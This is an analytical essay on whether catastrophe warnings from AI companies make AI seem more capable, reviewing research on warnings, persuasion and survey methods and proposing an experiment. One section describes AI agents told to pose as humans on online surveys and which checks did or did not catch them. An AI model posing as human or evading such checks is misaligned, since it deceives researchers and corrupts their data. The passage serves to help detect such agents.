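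Participants' written comments about trust are more informative than their ratings. In a follow-up survey, 27 of the 45 described being more cautious or sceptical when they used chatbots without the extension. Others became more trusting. The extension displayed "No issues detected" under replies that it hadn't flagged, and some participants took this as proof that the reply was right. One wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". Of the five people whose trust ratings rose, four linked the rise to reassurance from the extension or to replies that it hadn't flagged.

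This differs from the way critics say warnings help sell AI. People who see someone looking hard for problems may worry less about an AI that passes the inspection, without thinking it more capable. If catastrophe warnings from AI companies work similarly, people might trust the products a company releases because it has publicly refused to release others. Researchers could test this using Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and then release a version with added safeguards. They could tell some people only about the release, tell others about the earlier refusal as well, and ask both groups how safe and how capable they think the released model is.

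## Do warnings make other products look stronger?

The criti-hype claim depends on the general idea that a warning can make a product more attractive to buyers. Cigarettes, medicines and violent films have carried warnings for decades, and researchers have tested three reasons why warnings might have this effect. Buyers may take danger as a sign of potency, want what someone tells them to avoid, or trust a seller who admits a fault. Only the potency explanation matches the critics' account of AI. The other two effects could help a company sell AI without making anyone think it more capable.

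### Side effects as a sign of strength

Some patients do treat danger as evidence of strength. *Learning About and Living With Toxicity* studied people receiving immunotherapy, which stirs the immune system to attack cancer. One patient hoped every day for side effects and was happy to get a rash. Some participants in *Cancer patients’ experiences with immune checkpoint modulators* also took side effects as a good sign. These patients may not have made the link on their own, because clinicians sometimes teach it. One clinician told a patient that an immune system active enough to attack the wrong things was probably attacking the melanoma too.

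*A test of positive suggestions about side effects* (Fernandez, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier trial that supports the idea. Some participants received a painkiller with atropine, which dries the mouth. Noticing side effects changed people's beliefs about whether they had received the real painkiller, and those beliefs increased their pain relief. *Placebo and Side Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, a review of research on cough medicines, also argues that a dry mouth or nausea can convince patients that they are taking an active drug.

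Fernandez and colleagues then tested people who had no such doubt. They applied painful heat to the forearms of 66 healthy men before and after giving them a painkiller and atropine, which they passed off as a second painkiller. In a video, a doctor described the side effects to all the men, but told only half of them that a side effect might mean the drug was working. Pain fell by 1.05 points on a ten-point scale in that half and by 1.03 in the other. When asked how well the drugs would work, both halves gave an average rating of 6.0 out of 10.

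One result weakly supported the potency explanation. Men who reported more side effects also had more pain relief, but only in the half who had heard about the signal. The study was also too small to detect a modest effect, since Fernandez and colleagues designed it to detect an effect of about d = 0.7.

These results suggest that side effects help mainly by convincing people that a pill is real. A warning about AI might similarly impress someone who suspects the technology is mostly hype. People who already use chatbots, as most of Hou and colleagues' participants did, would need less convincing.

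Even people who see unpleasantness as a sign of potency may not want the product. *Poor-tasting pediatric medicines*, a review, quotes a caregiver in Uganda saying of a medicine that "if it wasn’t bitter, it would be fake". But in a choice experiment in Eswatini, describing a tuberculosis treatment as bitter made the odds of people choosing a different one about 3.5 times as high. Taste mattered more to them than cost or the length of treatment. The two studies involved different people and medicines, so the comparison is loose, but a parent could easily think a bitter medicine is more likely to be real and still prefer one that isn't bitter.

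Side effects can also make a medicine seem weaker. The experiment in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* found that people more readily believe in a useless treatment when it has no side effects. *Illusions of causality*, a review of how people come to see causes that aren't there, explains that side effects discourage people from taking a drug, which lets them see what happens without it.

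For example, a woman's headaches might clear up within an hour 70% of the time, with or without a pill. If she takes the pill for 18 of her next 20 headaches, she will see about 13 recoveries and credit the pill, with only two untreated headaches for comparison. If side effects lead her to take it for only ten of the 20, she will see about seven recoveries with the pill and seven without, and may realise it does nothing.

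### Forbidden films and cream cheese

Reactance is the unpleasant feeling people have when someone threatens their freedom to do something, and it can make them want to do it more. When a warning has this result, researchers call it the forbidden fruit effect. The opposite is the tainted fruit effect, in which a warning puts people off.

In 1996, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published a well-known test of warnings about violent television. According to Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, they gave 360 American college students one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films and found a forbidden fruit effect, meaning that warnings made the films more appealing. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, adds that warnings attracted more viewers than labels that only described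 the violence, especially when the warnings came from the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health spokesperson.

Bushman then ran a similar experiment on food. He offered 360 students full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. One group saw labels giving the fat content, another saw the same labels with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no labels. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese and then chose one to eat.

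Bushman's figures don't support his conclusion that the warning made people want the fatty cheese more. The warned students wanted it slightly more than those who saw only the fat content (d = 0.18), but the difference was not statistically significant. They wanted it no more than the students who saw no label, the comparison that matters to a seller deciding whether to issue a warning. When they chose what to eat, the warned students picked lower-fat cheeses than the students without labels (d = 0.24).

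Gosselt and colleagues report that a 2003 meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, which combined the results of many studies, found that warnings in media ratings made films, games and music less attractive to children under 8, more attractive to people aged 8 to about 22, and less attractive to older people. The average effect was 0.25 for males and almost zero for females. Most people who buy AI subscriptions or invest in AI companies are probably over 22, the age group that warnings tended to put off.

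Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the experiments had exaggerated the forbidden fruit effect by combining brief descriptions with very prominent warnings. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the real covers of unfamiliar DVDs and games, with age ratings and warning symbols of normal size. The pupils rated how attractive each product was on a ten-point scale.

Products rated too old for the pupils scored 6.01, compared with 6.00 for products with no age rating. Symbols warning of violence, sex and bad language made no difference to pupils aged 13 to 15, and lowered the score from 6.45 to 6.12 among those aged 9 to 11. Even the 270 most rebellious and excitement-seeking pupils showed no forbidden fruit effect. The study had enough participants to detect the average effect from earlier studies, so this is a serious failure to replicate. Some pupils may not have noticed the symbols, although the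 drop in the younger pupils' scores suggests that many did.

Gosselt and colleagues list nine earlier experiments, only one of which used realistic materials (album covers). In that experiment, warning labels made the albums less attractive. Warnings seem to make a product more attractive mainly when people know little else about it.

### Sellers who admit a fault

*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that a warning can increase sales. The researchers expected a warning in an advertisement to make the product less appealing but the advertisement more trustworthy, because it gave both sides. They also expected the gain in trust to matter more as time passed, based on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about near things in detail and distant things in general terms. They treated side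 effects as a detail and trustworthiness as a general impression.

They ran four small experiments in Israel. In the first, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand and could order packs for delivery within a day or in three months. In the second, 74 women who used artificial sweetener could buy a new one either immediately after seeing its advertisement or two weeks later. In the fourth, 76 men rated a hair-loss medicine at one of the same two times. In each of these experiments, half the participants saw the advertisement with a warning and half saw it without one.

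| Product and timing | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette packs ordered, delivery within a day | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarette packs ordered, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener packages ordered, immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener packages ordered, two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| Hair-loss medicine rating (1–7), immediately | 4.29 | 3.17 |
| Hair-loss medicine rating (1–7), two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 |

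Warnings reduced demand in the short term and increased it after a delay. Forgetting alone can't explain the increase, because people who had forgotten the warning should have wanted the product only about as much as people who never saw it. Twenty-three marketing professors surveyed for the study thought it more likely that evaluations would become less favourable over time.

The hair-loss experiment suggests that trust was the cause. Immediately after seeing the advertisement, people trusted it about equally with or without the warning (3.56 and 3.65 on a seven-point scale). Two weeks later, those who had seen the warning trusted it much more than those who hadn't (4.88 versus 3.35).

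The third experiment is weaker evidence. Its 34 participants saw an advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction medicine that warned of side effects such as heart disease. Men who thought the medicine would launch in a year found it more attractive than men who thought it would launch soon. But nobody saw the advertisement without the warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning caused the difference.

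The delayed backfire needs a much larger replication. Each group had only about 18 people, so the experiments could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate its size. The average of 5.16 cigarette packs had a standard deviation of 7.38, which suggests that a few people who ordered many packs account for much of that average.

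The warning also would not have helped every seller, because the sweetener sold best without one among people who could buy it immediately. Steinhart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no link between cigarette warnings and lower consumption, but that doesn't show that warnings raise sales.

They asked how attractive the products were and how many people would buy them, but not how strong or effective the products seemed. The results therefore support the idea that a warning can sell a product, but they don't show that it does so by making the product look more powerful.

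### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People can avoid most of the cancer risk from cigarettes by not smoking, but an AI catastrophe would harm them whether or not they had ever paid for a chatbot. Cancelling one subscription barely reduces the danger, so fear gives a customer less reason to cancel than a cancer warning gives a smoker to quit. In theory, this helps the critics' case, because even a small rise in perceived capability could then be enough to increase sales.

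But people may instead refuse to support a company they think is endangering everyone. The AI experiments on ordinary harms mostly found that bad news lowers interest in the products. People may also demand regulation, which could restrict AI for those who were never frightened by it.

The potency explanation works best when the same process causes both the harm and the benefit. An immune system that damages healthy tissue may also be destroying a tumour. Anthropic's warning about Mythos fits this pattern because a model that can find unknown software flaws can help both attackers and the people who fix those flaws. Readers could reasonably conclude that the model was good at finding flaws. A warning that developers can't control their systems has no such link between harm and benefit.

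The delayed backfire may not apply to catastrophe warnings either. Steinhart and colleagues asked 100 women what they remembered about the sweetener advertisement. Judges classed 21% of the memories as general, such as "I saw a warning", when the women answered within minutes, and 63% when they answered days later. Over time, the details of a side effect fade, and the impression that the seller is honest may remain. But the main point of a catastrophe warning is that humanity could end, and people will probably remember that even if they forget the rest.

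### When the company gives the warning

The candour explanation best fits a company that warns about its own model, because the company is both the seller and the source of the warning. Anthropic's Mythos announcement combined claims of ability with claims of danger, much as the advertisements in Israel did. If the warning makes people trust the company more, they may also believe its claims about the model's abilities, so candour could raise perceived capability indirectly. Candour can't explain why a warning from an independent scientist would help sales, but the potency explanation could apply to any speaker.

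Anthropic also withheld Mythos from the public, so the appeal of restricted things may have added to the effect. Forbidden fruit effects have appeared when people could not try a product and had little information about it, as was the case with Mythos. General warnings about extinction usually don't stop people from using a chatbot or tell them not to, so this explanation fits those warnings less well.

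The biggest problem for the candour explanation is that readers may not see a warning as candid. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test whether it matters if a seller gives a warning voluntarily, but their pilot studies failed because most participants didn't believe the warning was voluntary. Even if readers accept that nobody forced Anthropic to warn them about Mythos, they may still think, as Altman did, that the warning was marketing. Those readers would have no reason to trust the company more. No experiment on AI warnings has varied the speaker, so it is unclear how many people react this way.

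## What can a single reading session not show?

In the small Israeli experiments on cigarettes and medicines, warnings put buyers off at first and attracted them later. Almost all the experiments on AI warnings took their last measurement within minutes of the reading, a design called one-shot exposure. Some of its limits make warnings look more influential than they are, while others could hide the effect that critics of doom talk believe in, which is that warnings make people think AI is more capable.

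### How long the effect lasts

Much of a short message's effect fades within weeks. In an experiment reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders and recontacted participants after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

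The effects of a briefer treatment can fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, about either how Republicans think about environmental policy or cats and dogs. The policy chat made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that effect had gone a week later. The researchers pooled these results with another follow-up and estimated the remaining effect at d = 0.12.

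These figures are only a rough guide to written warnings, because an article can't answer a reader's objections as a conversation can. The evidence on news articles is somewhat more favourable to lasting effects. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of experiments that measured opinions more than once, concludes that most effects outlast the first exposure, but that how long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing messages. People who follow AI news see many competing messages. For example, Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news report from September 2026, covers both Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction and Donald Trump's claim that such fears are a hoax.

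A rise measured minutes after reading probably overstates the lasting effect of one warning. The share of Doomsday readers who expected AI to replace experts rose by nine points. If that rise was real and faded at the same rate as the British chatbot effect, three or four points would remain after a month.

Outside a study, though, people read many warnings. Political communication researchers Lecheler and Keer note that critics have faulted framing experiments for neglecting how news framing accumulates. Suppose that one warning raises a reader's rating of AI's capability by 0.1 points, and that 80% of any rise remains after a week. About 41% would remain after four weeks, close to the British figure. With one warning a week, the total rise would be 0.18 points after the second warning and 0.24 after the third, and would eventually level off at 0.5, five times the effect of a single reading.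 With one warning a month, it would level off at about 0.17. An experiment that measures only the first 0.1-point rise can't distinguish between these cases.

This calculation assumes that the tenth warning affects people as much as the first, which is doubtful.

### Readers who have heard it before

Political scientists use the term "pretreatment" for exposure to similar messages before a study. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) complain that almost all experiments on political messages pay little attention to it. They present two studies of how pretreatment affects results, and in one of them they controlled the earlier exposure.

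If people already know a message, an experiment measures only the effect of hearing it once more. Suppose someone's first AI warning raises their rating of AI's capability by 0.5 points, and each later warning adds half as much as the one before. After four warnings, their rating is about 0.94 points higher than it would have been, and a fifth adds only 0.03. If researchers give a fifth warning to half of a group who have all read four, they will find almost no difference between the two halves, even though the earlier warnings raised everyone's ratings by almost a point.

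By 2026 many participants must have been in this position. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a series of surveys that asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. That survey had 300 participants, some of whom didn't take the questions seriously, so the increase is more informative than the 34%. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

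Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, while Hou and colleagues were still recruiting, so people who took part later that month may have recently seen an Anthropic warning before they read the Doomsday packet. Recruitment dates could also differ between groups, so anyone reanalysing the data should check whether people who took part after the announcement gave higher initial ratings.

Two older results offer a partial check on pretreatment. Americans who read the "end of humanity" sentence in March 2020 had seen far less news about extinction, and their support for AI didn't rise either. But that survey measured support, not perceived capability, and its participants had grown up with films about killer robots. At the Harvard book talk, people who had heard little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Pretreatment would explain this, but so would the fact that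 people who know little about a subject have the most to learn.

Critics can use pretreatment to explain a null result, but they then need other evidence that the earlier warnings worked. Public approval doesn't provide it, because opinion of AI has become more negative. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the question was first asked in March, and 11% said its impact was positive. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Usage is better evidence for the critics, because Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites Quinnipiac surveys in which usage rose while opinions soured. But AI products also improved over those years, and people had reasons to use them that were unrelated to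 warnings.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who work out a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researcher hopes for, which psychologists call a demand effect. Hou and colleagues invited people to a study about perceptions of AI, so anyone who got the Doomsday packet could easily guess what its articles were for.

The risk is greatest when researchers ask people how their own views changed. In a pilot experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people educational material about catastrophic AI risks, which they read for about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. In the main AI Impacts poll, only a fifth of participants raised their estimate of AI risk after reading an argument. The materials differed, but the form of the question probably explains part of the gap.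 Someone who has just read about catastrophe can easily agree that the text made them more worried, even if their estimate of the risk has not changed.

Demand effects probably don't inflate every answer equally. Participants can easily guess that a frightening article should make people more afraid of AI and less supportive of it, so the measured rise in fear and fall in support may both be too large. Few would guess that it should also make AI seem more capable, and some might even rate its ability lower, to match the gloomy answers they have just given. The experiments may therefore overstate the evidence on support that counts against the critics, and understate any rise in perceived capability.

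Changing the questions between the two surveys makes the purpose less obvious, but it left Hou and colleagues with before-and-after scores that are hard to compare. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a better method, inviting participants to a second survey at least four weeks later and presenting it as an unrelated study. Of the original participants, 82% (1,627 people) came back, and there was no sign that any one group had dropped out more than the others.

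### Surveys that machines fill in

An online participant may be an AI agent, a program that reads a web page and clicks or types in it. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents on a survey about AI that they had already given to 3,242 Americans on Prolific, the site that many of the AI-warning studies used. The survey asked for words associated with AI, ratings of trust in AI and frequency of use, and a written explanation of how expert the person felt. Each agent took the survey 40 times, with instructions to adopt an invented identity and claim to be human.

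At least one check could catch each of the nine agents, but no check caught all of them. Logging attempts to paste text exposed GPT Agent and Perplexity Comet in every run. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot, flagged Browser Use and Manus every time. Three agents built from freely downloadable models never tried to paste, and reCAPTCHA flagged them in at most 30% of runs, but they always obeyed one type of instruction hidden from human readers.

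The agents' ratings were much closer to people's than their written answers were. This is a problem for research on AI warnings, most of which relies on ratings. If someone has an agent answer questions about trust in AI, its ratings may look ordinary.

The effect on the results depends on how agents react to the text. Suppose a warning raises real people's ratings by 0.1 points and one participant in ten is an agent. If the agents ignore the text, the average rise is 0.09 points. If they take it as a cue and raise their ratings by one point, the average rise is 0.19, almost double the true effect. The second case is plausible because a language model told to play a person who has just read an alarming article may act more alarmed than a real reader would.

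Rilla and colleagues note that estimates of how many agents take surveys are still low on most platforms. They doubt that this will last, since downloadable models cost nothing per survey beyond electricity and commercial ones cost between $0.04 and $1.81. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a longer task. Their reading test would not have stopped an agent, which can answer factual questions about an article it has just processed. Their web page's safeguards against copying and screenshots may have hindered one, though. Since written answers separated agents from people best, other researchers could use the descriptions from the writing task to look for agents in the sample.

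### Who gives the warning

Critics object mainly to warnings from the companies that build AI. The experiments mostly used warnings from other speakers or with no named speaker. The Doomsday packet mixed a report by Anthropic with texts from other sources, and the same people read all of them. The "end of humanity" sentence attributed its claim only to "some people".

Naming a company as the source of a warning could strengthen or weaken its effect. Readers who suspect a sales pitch may discount the warning, in which case company warnings have less effect than the experiments suggest. Readers who think a company knows its own model best and has little reason to criticize it may find the warning more convincing than the same words from a stranger.

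It is hard to isolate the effect of the speaker by comparing news outlets, because their items also differ in content. In April 2023, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, 350 Americans in seven groups of 50 each read or watched a different item on AI and extinction. Awareness of the risk rose in 52% of the group that got The Economist's item, and in about 30% of those who got Fox News items. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, against 55% and 62% for Fox, and *AI x-risk in the news* suggests that trusted sources persuade better. But two items from the same magazine, Time, had different effects. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 percentage points, while one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. Readers of an Existential Risk Observatory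 report on earlier surveys also gave different explanations for why a CNN clip did unusually well. One credited the reputation of Stephen Hawking, who appears in it, and another credited a different guest's smooth delivery.

Polls give some idea of how people react to warnings from those who build AI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected recorded spoken answers to questions about AI from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. One question quoted Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, saying that AI is an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority didn't trust him. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the thing he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed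 than most to manage the risk.

If these answers are typical, people can believe a warning and distrust the person who gives it. Company warnings could then still make AI seem more capable, but the critics' further claim that the public then defers to the companies would be less plausible. The Reuters/Ipsos poll is also evidence against deference, since 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

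None of this shows how many people think the warnings are marketing. Musk also doesn't represent other executives well, because people had strong opinions of him before he said anything about AI. Slingshot Strategies found that views of his chatbot, Grok, had more to do with him than with the product, while most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a poll on why respondents thought companies encourage people to use AI, with reasons ranging from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers. A similar question about why companies issue warnings would be more useful here.

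Fast Company's columnist thinks the warnings damage the companies. He cites a March NBC poll in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and partly blames executives who keep reminding customers how their products might ruin lives. The poll can't show that the warnings contributed, because respondents could also have been reacting to job losses, cheating and energy use.

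### Who reads it

Paid participants have to finish an article to get their money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a disaster that has no precedent. If so, many people outside a study would stop reading, and the experiments overstate the effect of warnings on the public. In November 2025, they could say that three years of prominent warnings had not mobilised people, but the rise in unprompted awareness during 2026 suggests that more people are now paying attention.

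The participants are also not typical of the public. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory report warned that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and said that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hou and colleagues were studying laypeople, so they reasonably excluded people with training in AI, but those people are among the most likely to advise an investment fund or a parliamentary committee.

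Those advisers matter because the critics' claim is often about money and political influence. Investors and people choosing a chatbot care about warnings for different reasons. An investor who concludes that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous may expect large profits from it, even if she doesn't like AI or want to use it. She may also expect lawsuits and strict regulation. Flat or falling enthusiasm among the public is therefore weak evidence of how investors react to warnings.

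Economists can study investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the price they would have expected from the rest of the market. If an AI company's shares rise 3% on the day it issues a warning, and similar companies' shares rise 1%, economists attribute the other 2% to the announcement. But warnings often arrive with news about the product, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, so even a clear rise could come entirely from the claim about what the product can do. Warnings from departing or dissenting staff give clearer evidence because they usually announce no new product, but economists would still have to average the results over many events.

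An experiment would separate the two messages more cleanly. Researchers could give professional investors the same description of a company, add a catastrophe warning to half of the copies and ask how much of a million-dollar fund each person would put into it. They could do the same with officials, using two versions of a briefing note. Small samples would limit such studies. Even if all 535 members of the US Congress took part, in two groups of about 267, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.24 or larger.

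### How many readers it takes

The number of people a study needs in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.1 the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group, and halving the effect size quadruples that number.

An effect of d = 0.1 is small but could be worth money. If willingness to pay for a chatbot follows a bell curve and the top 20% of people subscribe, moving everyone up by 0.1 standard deviations would raise that share to about 23%. Hou and colleagues similarly argue that even small effects could matter when a message reaches very many people.

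The study's 97 Doomsday readers were too few to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.1. Two groups of 97 would have about an 11% chance of detecting an effect that small, and an 80% chance only if the effect were about d = 0.4. The study compared people with themselves, which requires fewer participants, but 97 people still give an 80% chance of detection only if the average change is at least about 0.28 standard deviations of the individual changes.

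Small studies would also tend to exaggerate the effect severely. With 97 people per group, a difference must reach about d = 0.28 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1, any significant result in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true size. Readers should therefore be cautious about a dramatic result from a small study of AI warnings, whichever side it favours.

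Measuring people's views before they read the text reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If answers before and after reading correlate at 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, from 1,570 to roughly 800.

A follow-up needs far more people. If d = 0.1 fades to 0.04 after a month, a plain comparison of the groups would take about 9,800 people in each. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) addresses the same problem in its test of AI conversations on conspiracy theories about the Kirk assassination. Its preregistered second analysis predicted each person's belief a month later from that person's beliefs just before and just after the conversation. The weight on the belief just after the conversation shows how much of the immediate change tends to last. If that weight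 is 0.4 and the immediate effect was 0.1, the estimated effect after a month is 0.04.

This estimate goes wrong if something affects a person's answers both immediately after the message and at the follow-up, but not before. The researchers thought that unlikely because only a few minutes separated their first two measurements. In a study of AI warnings, demand effects could cause this error. Someone who guesses the study's purpose while reading may exaggerate their answers immediately afterwards and again a month later, and the analysis would count the exaggeration as a lasting change of belief.

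### A better experiment

The most useful study would give people the same warning from different speakers. Researchers could use a real warning, the 2023 open letter that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included independent researchers and figures from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One group would read an article that attributed the warning to the companies' executives, another would read a version that attributed it to a signatory who has criticised those companies, and a third would read a version that named no speaker. A control group would read an article of equal length on an unrelated subject, such as the history of container shipping.

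All participants would first answer a survey on several public issues, with the AI questions mixed in. A week later they would start reading, under a different study title. Half of each warning group would read one warning, and the other half would read one a week for four weeks, each in a new article with the same speaker. In weeks without a warning, the first half would read articles on other subjects so that both halves spent the same time reading. Four weeks after the last session, participants would answer the AI questions again in a survey presented as unrelated research.

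The questions would cover what AI can do now and what it will be able to do in ten years, as separate items with the same wording each time. Questions about trust, support and willingness to pay would come later in the survey. One question should have a known answer, such as how many planted software flaws a named model found. The model and test date need to stay fixed, since a newer model released during the study could make the correct answer look out of date.

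After the last survey, participants would explain in their own words why they thought the speaker had issued the warning. Asking earlier would reveal the study's purpose. Researchers would use the answers to measure how many people see company warnings as marketing and to help detect AI agents among the respondents.

This design has seven groups, two for each version of the warning and one control. If each group needs 800 people at the follow-up and 82% return, researchers would have to recruit about 6,800. That number is realistic, since the three experiments on existential-risk headlines had 10,800 participants in total, though keeping people for nine weeks would cost more than a single session. The sample would be large enough to detect a difference of d = 0.1 between any two groups soon after reading. To detect a faded effect a month later, researchers would have to combine the warning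 groups or use the persistence calculation.

If the executives' version raised ratings of present AI more than the critic's version did, the speaker's identity would matter, and people's written explanations would help to show whether they were responding to the executives' inside knowledge or their apparent candour. If all three versions raised ratings equally, the effect would come from the message itself, and independent scientists who warn about extinction would be advertising AI as effectively as the companies do.
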